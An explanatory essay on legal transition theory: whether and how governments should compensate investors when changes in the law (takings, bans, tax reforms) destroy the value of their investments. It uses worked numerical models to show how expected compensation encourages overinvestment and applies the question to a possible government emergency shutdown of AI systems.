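# Does promising compensation for a future shutdown encourage risky investment? Legal transition theory and the case of AI

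## Legal change, compensation and the incentive to invest

When a government changes the law, people who invested under the earlier rules can lose money. Legal transition theory, a branch of law and economics, studies whether the government should compensate them and how investors behave if they expect it to. In a typical case, a firm builds a foundry on land where the law allows one. Some years later, the city decides that the neighbourhood has grown too crowded for foundries and orders the firm to stop. The firm still owns the land, but the furnaces are now worth little more than scrap, so it asks the city for compensation.

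Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, used a foundry owner of this kind to introduce the problem, and he found American law on it full of paradox. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when government action against private property amounts to a "taking", and the courts had to decide case by case which losses counted. On his reading of the decisions, a city could forbid an owner to work his clay quarry and brickyard, for the neighbours' comfort, without paying him, but perhaps could not forbid a mine owner to dig coal, for the neighbours' safety, unless it paid. An owner who lost a foot or two of unused frontage to a road scheme would very likely be compensated, while a shopkeeper whose trade collapsed because the same scheme diverted the traffic might get nothing.

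A legal transition is a change in the law that alters the value of investments made under the earlier rules. The change need not be explicitly retroactive. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. If a new tax arrives after the first year and applies only from then on, lawyers will call it prospective, yet it affects twenty-nine of the thirty years' returns. Transitions also produce winners, such as a foundry that picks up customers from a competitor the new law shuts down. A change that investors all knew was certain when they invested is not a transition in this sense, because they had already allowed for it.

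### Four ways to soften the loss

Transition relief is anything that softens the loss from a legal transition. The city has four main kinds to choose from:

- Compensation: the city closes the foundry now and pays the firm for what it has lost.
- Grandfathering: the city bans new foundries and lets the existing one go on under the old rules.
- Delay: the city passes the ban today, but the ban takes effect in five years.
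- Phase-in: the city cuts the foundry's permitted output by a fifth each year until nothing is left.

These forms of relief are close substitutes for an investor. Kaplow points out that each can be converted into the cash payment worth the same to the owner, and that equal amounts of relief should have roughly the same effect on what people build and how much risk they carry.

For everyone else the choice matters a lot, especially when the activity does harm. If the foundry's fumes are poisonous, a ban with compensation stops them immediately. Grandfathering lets the old furnaces keep burning. Delay does too, and it also gives newcomers time to build, perhaps in a hurry, before the ban takes effect. For a given amount of relief in such a case, Kaplow therefore ranks compensation above grandfathering and grandfathering above delay. Governments mostly do the reverse. They rarely pay cash outside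 takings, but they routinely grandfather, delay and phase in reforms. Grandfathering can even leave an owner better off than before the reform, since a ban on new foundries shields the old one from competition.

### Expected relief as insurance

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss. The idea comes from insurance, where a householder with full cover against water damage has less reason to shut the windows before a storm. Insurers respond by inspecting the property, refusing to pay for rain that came in through an open window, or covering only part of the loss so that the customer still has some reason to be careful.

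When the insurer can see what the customer is doing, a better remedy is to base the premium on the expected loss. Suppose a warehouse on a flood plain has a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed during the policy. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, full cover costs $100,000 for a $1 million warehouse and $200,000 for a $2 million one. An owner who builds bigger pays for the extra risk at the outset, so he can insure fully and still have no reason to build more than the site justifies.

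Now suppose that the government promises to cover all flood losses at no charge. The larger warehouse no longer exposes its owner to any extra risk. He keeps the profits from dry years while taxpayers cover the flood losses, so he will tend to invest more on the flood plain than he would if his own money were at stake.

Expected relief from a change in the law can work in the same way. A firm that counts on payment if the city closes its foundry in effect has free insurance against the closure. Anticipated compensation, meaning payment for a future legal change that investors expect when they decide how much to invest, can therefore affect how large a foundry the firm builds. A completely unexpected payment comes too late to affect that decision, because the firm has already built. Investors can expect compensation without a formal promise. If legislatures have grandfathered existing plants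 every time for thirty years, a sensible firm will plan for them to do so again.

Compensation may encourage overinvestment, meaning more investment than is best for society given the chance of a justified shutdown. This concern applies fully only if the shutdown is justified. Kaplow accepts that if governments ban useful products by mistake, fear of a ban discourages production that society would have wanted.

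### Before the investment and after it

Economists distinguish two sets of questions about the foundry. The ex ante questions arise at the time of investment and concern whether the firm builds a foundry at all and, if so, how large and on which site. At the time of the shutdown, the ex post questions are whether the closure goes ahead and who bears the loss if it does.

Kaplow argues that compensation distorts investment before any reform, because firms anticipate the payment and build accordingly. People who look only at the second moment, when the firm has already spent its money, tend to find compensation harmless, since a payment then moves the loss from the owners to the taxpayers without changing the number of furnaces. Some writers went further and argued that a duty to pay could never block a worthwhile reform, since a government that gains more from the reform than the owners lose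 can afford to pay them and still come out ahead. Kaplow answers that the distortion occurs even if the duty to pay has no effect on which reforms pass.

A government's aims before and after a loss can also conflict. Before a flood, it would like people to believe that it won't provide relief, so that they build on higher ground. Afterwards, it will want to help the victims. Kaplow doubts that a government can keep refusing relief in advance and then granting it, because investors will learn to expect payment. He therefore evaluates transition policies by assuming that investors know the policy when they invest and that the government will carry it out. He says that he makes this assumption to keep the analysis manageable and doesn't claim that it describes real governments. Much of the later dispute is about what happens when the assumption fails.

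### From protecting reliance to shaping investment

For a long time most lawyers viewed legal change from the standpoint of the investor who had relied on existing law. *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* (Hasen 2010) traces this "old view" to two beliefs. The first was that fairness requires people to be able to know the rules before they act. The second was that unreliable law is inefficient because people waste effort guarding against changes to it. The view was also popular among politicians. In 1985 Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the tax-writing committee of the US House of Representatives, promised that nobody would be "penalized tomorrow for doing something that's perfectly permissible today".

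The efficiency argument drew on the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that property is essentially an expectation that the existing rules will continue. He thought people would not work hard or invest freely unless they could count on keeping a good share of what they produced. Later critics of compensation had the opposite concern, that it would lead people to invest too much.

Michelman turned Bentham's concern into a rule for deciding when to pay. He compared three quantities. Efficiency gains (*E*) are the benefits of a measure minus the losses it inflicts. Settlement costs (*S*) are the time, effort and resources that it takes to settle the claims, including those of everyone else whose claim looks the same. Demoralization costs (*D*) are what society suffers if it does not pay: the distress of the losers and their sympathisers at going unpaid, and the future production lost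 because they, and others who fear the same treatment, invest less or turn to unrest. A government that pays incurs *S*, and one that refuses incurs *D*, so it should choose the smaller:

- adopt the measure only if *E* is greater than the smaller of *S* and *D*;
- if it goes ahead, pay compensation when *S* is less than *D*, and otherwise do not.

Suppose that closing the foundry would benefit the neighbours by $5 million more than it costs the firm, that settling the claims would cost $1 million in fees for valuers and lawyers, and that refusing to pay would do $2 million of damage to morale. The city should close the foundry and pay compensation. If a thousand other landowners could bring the same claim and settlement costs rose to $3 million, the city should close the foundry without paying. If the net benefit of closing were only $500,000, it should leave the foundry open. The calculation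 leaves out the compensation itself because it only transfers money from the city to the firm.

The weakness is that nobody can observe *D*. Michelman recognised that asking owners would not help, because they may not know how demoralised they will be and have good reason to exaggerate. He also recognised that the scheme works only if losses caused by government discourage people more than losses from earthquakes do. His best defence of this assumption was that people can insure against random misfortune, whereas a majority that has singled them out once may do it again, and they will spend their energy trying to prevent it. He left open whether people behave like this.

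Michelman also did not think that such calculations settled everything. He drew on the philosopher John Rawls to ask what principles people would accept if each had to consider that they might end up in the worst position a rule could create. Such people could accept unequal burdens if the arrangement could reasonably be expected to benefit everyone, including those who ended up worst off. Michelman therefore thought the proper test of a claim for compensation was whether it would be fair to carry out the measure without paying the claim. He thought courts were poorly placed to apply this test and wanted legislatures and agencies to do more of the work.

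The sharpest challenge to the old view came from tax law. The main example in *Legal Transitions* (Graetz 1977) is the rule that exempts interest on certain state and city bonds from federal income tax. If Congress repealed the exemption, someone who had recently bought a thirty-year bond would lose heavily. On the old view, Congress should at least keep the exemption for bonds already sold. Graetz denied that either fairness or efficiency required this.

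Graetz argued again in *Retroactivity Revisited* (1985) that the line between retroactive and prospective laws is an illusion, because every change in economic law affects the value of things people already own. He considered the appeal to reliance circular, because investors expect protection largely because Congress has usually given it, and they would stop expecting it if Congress stopped. What people are entitled to expect therefore has to be decided on other grounds. On efficiency, he noted that investors also lose money when tastes or technology change, and economists do not ask the government to compensate them. He saw no general reason to treat losses from politics differently. Congress's past protection of investors was also inconsistent. As Hasen recounts the argument, when Congress ended a tax break for buying machinery, it might protect those who had bought the machines, but no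 one proposed to protect the manufacturers who had enlarged their factories to make them.

Graetz thought relief could sometimes be justified for people who lose from a reform, mainly when their losses are large. He also conceded that relief might sometimes be needed to get a good reform through Congress. For this purpose, he thought delay or a phase-in was often better than grandfathering, which postpones the reform's benefits, complicates the law and rewards aggressive tax planners.

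*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) extended Graetz's argument about taxes to all changes in government policy, including takings, deregulation and court rulings on liability. Kaplow observed that governments gave relief freely in some of these fields and none in others, although the economic effects were much alike, and he argued that markets generally handle the risk of legal change better than government relief does. According to Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, the article overturned the conventional wisdom. But Hasen objects that the newer school treats an act of the legislature like a natural event such as a flood, and he thinks that reliance still explains more about how law should change than its critics allow. Kaplow wrote in 2003 that readers had often overlooked his qualifications, and he partly blamed his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

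Artificial intelligence raises the same problem. Companies are investing in AI models and in the chips, data centres and power that run them, and a government may one day want to halt part of this build-out through an emergency shutdown, an order to suspend or end the operation or development of an AI system because of danger. The June 2026 order against models made by the AI company Anthropic turned the owners' possible claims into a practical question. If governments promised in advance to compensate owners, companies might build more and build faster, because taxpayers would carry part of the risk, and a shutdown would then have to stop more. The same promise might also give companies and their investors less reason to fight the order, so that a government could act sooner.

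## Why guaranteed compensation can lead to too much investment

Kaplow's case against transition relief builds on Graetz's comparison of legal changes to ordinary business risks. Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, claimed that for virtually any policy change one can find a market event that would affect investors in the same way. If the state rescued manufacturers whose products had gone out of fashion, firms would build too many factories for passing fashions. Kaplow thought the same reasoning applied to a factory whose product the government bans.

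*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) gives the example of a firm that sees a fifty percent chance that its product will prove dangerous and the government will ban it. The firm invests more if it is promised full compensation, because it then earns a return whether or not the product is banned, instead of only half the time.

The extra investment is wasteful because the firm's loss is also a loss to society. Once a product is too dangerous to sell, machinery that can make nothing else is useless. Compensation repays the owner, but it doesn't recover the steel and labour that went into the machinery. Economists call a cost that one person's decision imposes on others an externality, and they usually want the decision-maker to bear it. Without compensation, the investor bears the whole loss of the machinery. Compensation shifts that loss to taxpayers, so on Kaplow's account it creates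 an externality.

An investor who bears the risk may already have been compensated for it through a lower price. Shapiro (2002), in *Taking the Castle*, discusses a developer named Haas. After San Francisco granted him a permit for an apartment building, Haas paid about $1.6 million to complete the site. Neighbours protested, the city limited the height of new buildings, and the land lost much of its value. A court refused him compensation. Shapiro sympathises with Haas, but asks whether the land might have cost $2 million if the city had guaranteed no further restrictions. If so, Haas received a discount of about $400,000 for accepting the risk, and compensation would have paid him for it again.

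Whether the argument holds when the government is wrong to act depends on the kind of loss. If a city demolishes a building to make way for a road, the building is lost whether or not the road was worth having, so a builder who sees the road coming should build less. A mistaken ban on a useful product is more complicated. The specialised machinery still loses its value, so it is better to have less of it, but fear of the ban also discourages useful production, as Kaplow accepts.

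### Private insurance as the benchmark

Protecting people from ruin could justify compensation even if it leads to some wasteful investment, but Kaplow argues that investors can usually protect themselves at a lower cost. Much legal change falls on large companies whose shareholders own small stakes in many firms, so a ban on one company's product costs each of them little. Others can buy insurance. Kaplow's 1986 article judged government relief against these private arrangements.

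Insurers can sometimes cover a loss without encouraging the customer to be careless. One way is to charge a premium that rises with the amount invested, as with the warehouse on the flood plain. Another is to fix the payment in advance and tie it to an event. A flood policy could pay according to how high the water rises, regardless of the owner's actual damage. The owner then has good reason to build modestly and move his stock upstairs. Kaplow suggests that a defence contractor could likewise insure against a change in government policy by tying the payment to the size of the defence budget.

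His 1989 model puts these ideas into equations. Identical investors who dislike risk each choose an investment *k* and buy insurance at a premium equal to the expected payout. The government changes the law with a known probability *p*. The change causes a loss *L(k)*, the difference between what the investment yields under the old law and under the new one. Insurance covers a share *q* of the loss. The government covers a share *g* and funds this with a tax that does not depend on how much any one investor has invested.

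Society does best if each investor stops at the point where one more dollar would, on average, just earn itself back. If insurers can observe how much each customer invests, or can write policies that pay a fixed sum when the law changes, investors reach this point without any relief. With relief, they continue until

expected net return on the last dollar = −*p* × *g* × *L′(k)*

where *L′(k)* is the amount that one more dollar of investment adds to the loss. Suppose that the law has a one-in-five chance of changing, the government covers the whole loss, and each extra dollar invested adds a dollar to it. The last dollar then loses 20 cents on average. The investor spends it anyway, because it also raises the payment he can expect from the government by 20 cents.

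Kaplow then considers insurers who can observe neither investment nor legal changes and simply pay a share of whatever the customer loses. Private insurance now suffers from moral hazard too, because a customer with more cover invests more freely. The insurer has to charge a higher premium to account for this, so the customer stops short of full cover. Suppose he would insure half the loss. If the government covered half for free, in the model he would still buy some private insurance on top, because a little extra cover makes him noticeably safer and the insurer charges only for its own share of the risk. The government bears half of any additional loss, and he pays no premium for that half. He may end up with 70 percent of the loss covered, and he invests more as a result.

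Relief leaves the investor worse off. Without it, he could have bought 70 percent cover himself, at a fair premium equal to the smaller premium plus the share of the tax that he pays with relief. He preferred 50 percent because the extra safety was not worth what it cost him. Relief therefore gives him a combination of safety and cost that he would otherwise turn down. Kaplow concludes that, in the model, any relief is worse than none.

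Relief paid only for uninsured losses tends instead to make owners buy too little insurance. If the government will cover half of any uninsured loss, an owner who buys a dollar of private cover pays the full premium but gains only fifty cents of protection, because he gives up the government's half. A programme meant to reduce risk may therefore leave people bearing more of it.

These results assume that people can buy insurance at a fair price, but Kaplow discusses several reasons why they might not be able to. Separate contracts against every possible change in the law would be expensive to write, whereas a government has to arrange compensation only if the change happens. A firm may know more than its insurer about the hidden dangers of its product, so the insurer may charge too much or refuse to insure it. People may also wrongly believe that a ban or a flood will never affect them. Compensation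 would not make such people invest more, because they already ignore the danger.

Kaplow prefers compulsory insurance to free relief even for people who ignore the danger. Someone who must pay a premium before building on a flood plain faces the cost of the location's risk even if he doesn't expect a flood. But someone must still estimate the chance of a loss to set the premium, which is difficult for a new technology that no government has ever banned. Diversified shareholders can manage without such an estimate, so the argument from private insurance is strongest for large listed companies and weaker for a small landowner whose wealth is all in one plot.

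### Windfall gains and past harm

Changes in the law can also make an investment more valuable, and the 1989 model covers gains by reversing the sign of the loss. A tax on the windfall then corresponds to compensation, and it leads to too little investment. Kaplow illustrates this with research on countering terrorism. Suppose the threat grows and the government subsidizes such research. It may want to exclude firms already doing the work, since it need not pay them to start. But a firm deciding years earlier whether to begin would foresee missing the subsidy in exactly the circumstances that made its research most valuable, so it would be less likely to go ahead.

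In practice, people who lose from a legal change ask for relief, but hardly anyone asks the government to tax those who gain. When a government builds a road, for example, it pays in full for the land it seizes but rarely collects from nearby owners whose land rises in value. An investor who expects this treatment has a reason to seek out investments whose value depends heavily on future policy, because he keeps the gains and the public covers the losses.

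Kaplow argues that the maker of a dangerous product should be denied compensation when the government bans it and should also be liable for the harm it did before the ban. A product may do harm for years before the regulator discovers it. If the government only bans it from then on, the maker keeps the profits from those years while others bear the harm. Firms that expected to be liable would make less of anything they suspected was dangerous. They would also have a reason to investigate the danger, which they are often better placed to do than the government.

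He makes an exception for harm that arises from a change in circumstances. For example, an old product might begin to interfere with newly invented electronic equipment. Its makers did no damage before the equipment existed, so charging them for the past would discourage production that was harmless at the time. A ban that starts when the interference starts is enough.

### Land in the path of a road

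Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, studied whether a government should pay for property it takes for public use. Kaplow credits them with the first formal proof that expected compensation leads to overinvestment. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, set out a simple version of the model. An owner first decides how much to spend on improving land, for instance by building a house, and cannot recover the money later. The government then takes the land with a known probability *p*, and if it does, the improvements are lost.

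In this model, the government takes the land if and only if some outside event creates a need for it. Nothing the owner builds affects that decision. Shapiro recalls that his later co-author Bill Fischel liked to compare such a government to "a five hundred pound gorilla".

Let *V(k)* be the market value of the land after the owner has spent *k* on it. Each extra dollar raises this value, but by less than the dollar before. If *B* is the value of the land to the public once the government has taken it, the expected value to society is

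*pB* + (1 − *p*)*V(k)* − *k*.

The public value *B* does not depend on the house, because the government will knock it down if it takes the land. The best investment is therefore the one at which (1 − *p*)*V′(k)* = 1, where *p* is the probability of a taking and *V′(k)* is the value that one more dollar of building adds to the land. At this level of investment, the last dollar spent adds one dollar of expected value. The owner should therefore build less when a taking is more likely.

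An owner who expects compensation of *C(k)* will instead build until

*pC′(k)* + (1 − *p*)*V′(k)* = 1.

The two conditions agree if *C′(k)* is zero, meaning that an extra dollar of building does not change the payment. Any fixed payment, including zero, meets this requirement, but paying full market value does not. If *C(k)* = *V(k)*, the owner builds until *V′(k)* = 1, as he would if there were no chance of the government taking the land.

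Blume and his colleagues reached essentially the same conclusions when landowners disliked risk. Economists came to call the finding the "no-compensation result", though Miceli and Segerson consider the original analysis more subtle than the name suggests. Shapiro himself later wrote that the logic was sound but that zero compensation was impractical in a democracy, because it would be grossly unfair to make a few landowners bear the cost of a road that everyone uses. He also accepted that real public agencies have their own aims and seldom behave like the government in the model.

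Some later models do not produce overinvestment. In *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, Miceli (2007) assumes that landowners themselves authorise how much land the government acquires, and finds that they invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule. This assumption may suit a town planning a road across its own land, but a firm with a hazardous plant is different, because most of the people who would pay its compensation have no share in the plant.

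### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the form of compensation matters. Suppose a firm invests *k* in a plant that earns revenue of 20√*k* if it stays open, with all amounts in millions of dollars. An investment of 64 earns 160, and an investment of 100 earns 200. There is a 0.2 chance that the government will find the plant dangerous and shut it down before it earns anything, leaving it worthless. The shutdown is justified and comes in time to prevent any harm. Social surplus is the expected revenue minus the investment.

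Without compensation, the firm expects revenue of 0.8 × 20√*k*, or 16√*k*. Investing another million adds 8/√*k* million to expected revenue, which is worthwhile until *k* reaches 64. At that point the firm expects revenue of 128 million and a profit of 64 million. Because the firm bears all the costs and receives all the revenue, the investment that is best for the firm is also best for society.

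If the government promises to pay the revenue that the firm would have earned, the firm receives 20√*k* whether or not the plant closes. It therefore invests until 10/√*k* equals 1, which happens at 100. Its expected profit rises from 64 to 100, but 40 of this comes from taxpayers. Social surplus is 160 − 100, or 60. The last million invested adds only $800,000 to the plant's expected revenue.

A promise to refund only the cost of the plant is less expensive for taxpayers but leads to the same investment. If the plant closes, the firm breaks even, and if it stays open, the firm earns its revenue minus its cost. The chance of a shutdown affects how often the firm makes a profit but not which size of plant is most profitable, so the firm again invests 100.

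| Payment if the government closes the plant | Investment | Firm's expected profit | Expected cost to taxpayers | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Fixed sum of 40 | 64 | 72 | 8 | 64 |
| Half the cost of the plant | 79 | 71 | 8 | 63 |
| Full cost of the plant | 100 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Full lost revenue | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The fixed sum leaves investment at 64 because a larger plant brings no larger payment. It costs taxpayers about as much as refunding half the plant's cost. Kaplow accepts that fixed payments would cause no distortion in his model, but points out that governments seldom pay this way. In a road scheme, an owner with a house and an owner with an empty plot would have to receive the same amount, unless the government could set a separate sum for each in advance. Blume and Rubinfeld (1998), in *Compensation for Takings*, similarly recommend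 that the kind of compensation should depend on how much owners can influence the way it is measured.

In this example, full compensation raises investment by more than half but reduces social surplus only from 64 to 60. The first few million invested beyond the optimum return almost as much as they cost, so the loss starts small and grows gradually. Refunding half the cost reduces surplus by less than 1. Compensation could still be worth paying if it had another benefit worth more than 4, such as getting a necessary shutdown carried out sooner.

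With these figures, the loss grows with the square of the chance of a shutdown. If that chance were 50%, the best investment would be 25, giving a surplus of 25. A firm that expected full compensation would still invest 100, and the surplus would be zero.

### When a larger investment makes a shutdown more likely

The reasoning so far applies when a small plant is as likely to be shut down as a large one. Blume and colleagues found that, in general, neither zero nor full compensation is efficient when a taking depends on what the owner does with the land.

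In one version of this problem, owners overbuild to keep their land from being taken. Miceli and Segerson describe a government that takes land only when it is worth more to the public than to its owner. An owner who expects too little compensation may build a bigger house than he needs so that planners route the road elsewhere. An owner who expects too much may leave his land bare in the hope that they choose it. Fixing the payment at the value the land would have with the right amount of building removes both incentives. Kaplow doubts that such overbuilding is common. An owner with a bigger house also loses more if the road comes anyway, and a single house will rarely divert a road.

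With a dangerous activity, the effect is likely to run the other way. A larger chemical works stores more poison, so there is more for an accident to release and more reason to close the works. Suppose that the chance of a shutdown in the worked example is *k*/320. A plant costing 64 still has a 0.2 chance of closure, but a plant costing 100 has a chance of about 0.31. Expected social surplus becomes

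(1 − *k*/320) × 20√*k* − *k*

and is highest when the firm invests about 40. The chance of a shutdown is then about 0.12 and the surplus about 71.

A firm that bears its own losses will choose 40 on its own, because it takes into account that a larger plant puts more money at stake and makes it more likely to lose the revenue from the whole plant. Compensation for lost revenue removes both considerations. The firm receives 20√*k* whatever happens, so it invests 100, just as before. The surplus falls by about 33, to 37.5, compared with a fall of 4 when the chance of a shutdown was fixed. Compensation also makes a shutdown two and a half times as likely.

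The other forms of payment also have different effects here. A firm that expects a refund of its costs invests about 55, since it would still lose its profit in a shutdown and so has some reason to avoid one. A fixed payment of 40, which previously left investment unchanged, now raises it from about 40 to about 44, because a larger plant gives the firm a better chance of collecting the money.

Compensation is a more serious matter for dangerous activities than for land beside a possible road. A landowner who builds too much wastes bricks and labour, but the owner of a hazardous plant who does so also makes an emergency more likely. The same may be true of AI developers, if larger systems are the ones a government is most likely to have to stop. Kaplow left this possibility out of his 1989 model by assuming a fixed probability of government action, though he mentioned in a note that investors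 might influence it through lobbying, bribery or their choice of investments.

Miceli and Segerson report that zero compensation fails in general when an owner can affect the chance of a taking. They cite work by Innes on land that the government may want to preserve as habitat for an endangered species. An owner who expects no payment has a reason to cut down the trees before anyone finds the animals, which destroys what the public would gain from the taking. The example of the chemical works is different because the public gains from a shutdown by being rid of a danger. An owner who makes the works less dangerous to avoid a shutdown is doing what the public wants. Compensation may save the forest, but it weakens the owner's reason to keep the chemical works small.

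Refusing compensation does not always bring investment down to the best level. If a firm is not liable for the harm its plant does before a shutdown, it will build too much even if it expects no compensation. A similar problem arises when many firms contribute to the same danger and the government would close them all together. Suppose the chance of a shutdown depends in the same way on the average investment across a large industry. Each firm's own plant hardly changes the average, so the firm treats the chance as given. Without compensation, every firm invests 64, and the chance of a shutdown is 0.2. If they all expect payment for lost revenue, they invest 100. To bring them down to 40, the government would need another measure, such as a limit on the size of plants or a charge that rises with size.

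## When compensation improves decisions

The argument so far depends on two assumptions, that the owner cares only about average profit and that the government closes a plant only when it should. Few real owners and governments fit these assumptions, and when either fails, compensation can improve the owner's investment decision, the government's shutdown decision, or both.

### Insurance that nobody sells

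Blume and Rubinfeld argue that the government should pay for takings because owners cannot buy insurance against them. Suppose 1,000 people each own nothing but a plot worth $1 million, and the city will take ten of the plots for a road. Without compensation, each owner has a one percent chance of losing everything. If the city pays in full and taxes every owner $10,000 to cover the cost, everyone ends up with $990,000. Average wealth is the same either way, but owners who dislike risk will prefer compensation. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, show that risk-averse owners want full compensation as long as it doesn't change how much they invest.

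Fear of an uninsured loss can also make owners invest too little. In the worked example, where the plant earns 20√*k* million and has a 0.2 chance of closing, a firm that maximizes average profit invests 64 million without compensation. If the plant instead belongs to one person with a fortune of 100 million, who is barely willing to accept an even chance of doubling or halving her wealth, she invests only about 35 million. Social surplus then falls from 64 million to just under 60 million, about the same as when full compensation leads the firm to invest 100 million.

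Kaplow replies that Blume and Rubinfeld considered risk but played down incentives, while their earlier article with Shapiro considered incentives but played down risk. He argues that a sound answer has to weigh both together. But Miceli and Segerson point out that when Kaplow favored private insurance over government relief in his 1986 article, he didn't explain why owners can't buy insurance against takings.

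Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, tried to explain why American firms could not buy insurance against new regulation. Firms could insure their foreign assets against seizure by the host government, but those policies did not cover ordinary regulation. Masur and Nash think even large companies would want insurance against regulation, because managers cannot diversify the risk to their jobs the way shareholders diversify their investments.

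They do not think moral hazard explains the lack of insurance against legal change, because an insurer could promise a fixed sum, such as $10 million to a car maker if Congress enacts a carbon tax. The car maker might then stop lobbying against the tax, or even lobby for it if its competitors had less coverage, but the insurer could hire its own lobbyists and forbid the car maker to lobby.

They don't think customers would know much more than insurers. A chemical company has little private information about what a federal agency will do, whereas a homeowner may hear at a town meeting that a road is coming. An insurer could also avoid ruin by covering different firms for different chemicals.

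In their view, insurers would struggle to price the risk of regulatory change. A motor insurer has records of millions of drivers, and one 27-year-old with a family car behaves much like another. American federal agencies together issue fewer than a thousand regulations a year, and each depends on who runs the agency, who chairs the relevant committee and what scientists have recently found. After the Environmental Protection Agency sets a limit on arsenic in drinking water, it may tighten, relax or keep that limit, and the first decision does little to help an insurer predict which.

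A government that compensates owners after the event doesn't need to estimate these odds, but only because it charges no premium for the insurance. Masur and Nash's reassurance about ruinous losses depends on each regulation taking away only part of a firm's business. An order to close every plant of one kind would be more like the hurricanes that insurers are already reluctant to cover.

Adler accepts that gaps in the insurance market might justify government cover, but he questions whether the benefits of refusing relief can always be weighed against the harm. He imagines a planner who wants only to maximise overall welfare and is deciding whether to fine firms for conduct that was legal at the time. The fines hurt some people, while the caution they encourage saves others from injury. Adler says he doesn't know which outcome is better and suspects there may be no answer, in which case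 the planner could flip a coin. Refusing to pay for a closure raises the same difficulty, since it hurts some owners to make others more careful.

Adler also considers the objection that unfair treatment itself lowers welfare, because people dislike seeing anyone treated unfairly. Kaplow agrees that such feelings would count, according to their measured strength. He is unsure how strong they would be if nobody expected compensation and private insurance were better developed.

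### A government that ignores the owner's loss

Suppose the plant would earn 160 million if it stayed open, and closing it would prevent 50 million of harm. Closing it would leave society 110 million worse off. A government with fiscal illusion ignores costs outside its own budget, so it will close the plant if it pays no compensation. If it has to pay the owner 160 million, it will leave the plant open. Miceli and Segerson describe such a government as acting whenever the public benefit exceeds the payment, so it decides correctly only if the payment equals the owner's loss.

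*Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922) was a dispute over a law that banned coal mining where it would make the ground cave in. The US Supreme Court thought that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every fall in property values that a law caused. The Court also feared that a government that never had to pay would keep regulating until private property disappeared.

Fischel and Shapiro built a model of the compromise, which Miceli and Segerson set out. Citizens agree on a compensation rule before they know whose land the government will take. A majority whose land is safe then decides how many plots to take. The government pays a fraction *α* of each plot's market value *V*, and taxes all *n* landowners to fund it. The majority keeps taking plots until the benefit of one more to each citizen has fallen to *αV*/*n*, whereas the best stopping point is *V*/*n*. Owners, meanwhile,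 invest until

(1 − *p* + *αp*)*V′(k)* = 1.

Without compensation, investment is at the right level but there are too many takings. Full compensation corrects the number of takings but causes too much investment, so the best fraction is somewhere in between. In the worked example, paying half of the lost revenue would bring investment to 81, compared with 64 under no compensation and 100 under full compensation. The majority would then count half of the owner's loss when deciding whether to take.

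Underpaid owners also spend money resisting. Shapiro notes that they lobby, sue and stir up public opinion to push a project onto someone else's land, which uses up resources and produces nothing. He concludes that zero compensation is efficient only if the government cares solely about efficiency or if owners cannot influence it.

Kaplow replies to the argument from fiscal illusion that officials who ignore losses because they don't bear them may ignore gains for the same reason. Closing a plant might prevent illness costing 300 million, but very little of that saving would appear in the budget of the agency that closes it. If the agency has to pay the owner 160 million and gets no credit for the illness prevented, it may leave a dangerous plant running. A duty to pay therefore improves shutdown decisions only if officials already give proper weight to the danger.

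### Whether the new law is a good one

According to Masur and Nash, the legal scholar Saul Levmore agrees with Graetz that it is often efficient for firms to anticipate a new law, but adds that some good laws can pass only with relief for those who could block them. Anticipation is much less useful if the law is bad. Because relief weakens a new law's effect, Kaplow's 2003 framework treats it as harmful when the law is good and helpful when it is not, and he notes that it would be best to delay a thoroughly bad reform forever.

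The risk of mistaken laws is a better argument for exemptions than for compensation, unless having to pay stops the government from making the mistake. Cash repays the owner but does not restore the lost output. Suppose the plant in the worked example is harmless, so that any closure would be a mistake. A firm that expects an exemption invests 100, the plant always runs, and social surplus is 200 − 100 = 100. A firm that expects cash also invests 100, but the government still closes the plant one time in five, so the surplus is 60, lower than the 64 it would be with no relief.

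Anticipating some changes in the law serves no useful purpose. Kaplow describes a government that moves its tax year from July–June to January–December. If the switch is careless, six months of income will be taxed twice or not at all, and businesses will rush to shift profits out of those months or into them. A transitional half-year avoids the problem. Masur and Nash report that the tax scholar Daniel Shaviro likewise favours relief more readily for changes in accounting rules than for changes in policy. For policy changes, he would ideally compensate the losers and charge the winners, but because governments seldom manage to charge the winners, he would deny relief to the losers too.

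Another tax scholar, Kyle Logue, considers promises that governments make to attract investment. If Congress offers a tax break for building a certain kind of factory but may later withdraw it, firms will discount the offer, and Congress will have to make it more generous to get the same number of factories. Kaplow answers that Logue is comparing what the two policies cost the treasury, when he should be considering how many factories society should want. Congress may withdraw the tax break because it has learned that the factories are less useful than it thought. If so, a firm that hesitates because the tax break might be withdrawn is doing what society would want.

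### Firms that already complied

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, defends some exemptions from a new law even when the law is right. He asks whether a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the rules required, should have to replace it now that a better one is available. To put invented figures on his example, suppose that the old scrubber prevents $7 million of harm, while the new one costs $6 million and prevents $10 million. A new factory should install the new scrubber, because the harm prevented exceeds the cost. The old factory would spend the same $6 million to prevent only another $3 million of harm, so the regulator should let it keep its old scrubber. If the regulator cannot treat old and new factories differently, it should leave the rule alone until the gains at new factories outweigh the waste at old ones.

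The argument applies only to precautions that last. If a firm protects the public by inspecting its tanks for leaks, last year's inspections do not make this year's cheaper, and the firm should follow the new rule like everyone else. The argument also applies only where the law sets a standard. A factory that has to pay for all the harm it does will choose to pay another $3 million in damages rather than $6 million for a scrubber, so it needs no exemption. Shavell therefore finds Graetz, Kaplow and Shaviro's opposition to grandfathering misleading for safety and pollution standards, though still relevant to taxes.

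A firm can face a similar problem if it improves its equipment before the law requires it, because the standard may soon change again. Masur and Nash write that Nash and Richard Revesz had earlier suggested protecting such firms for a limited time, so that the fear of paying twice does not deter them.

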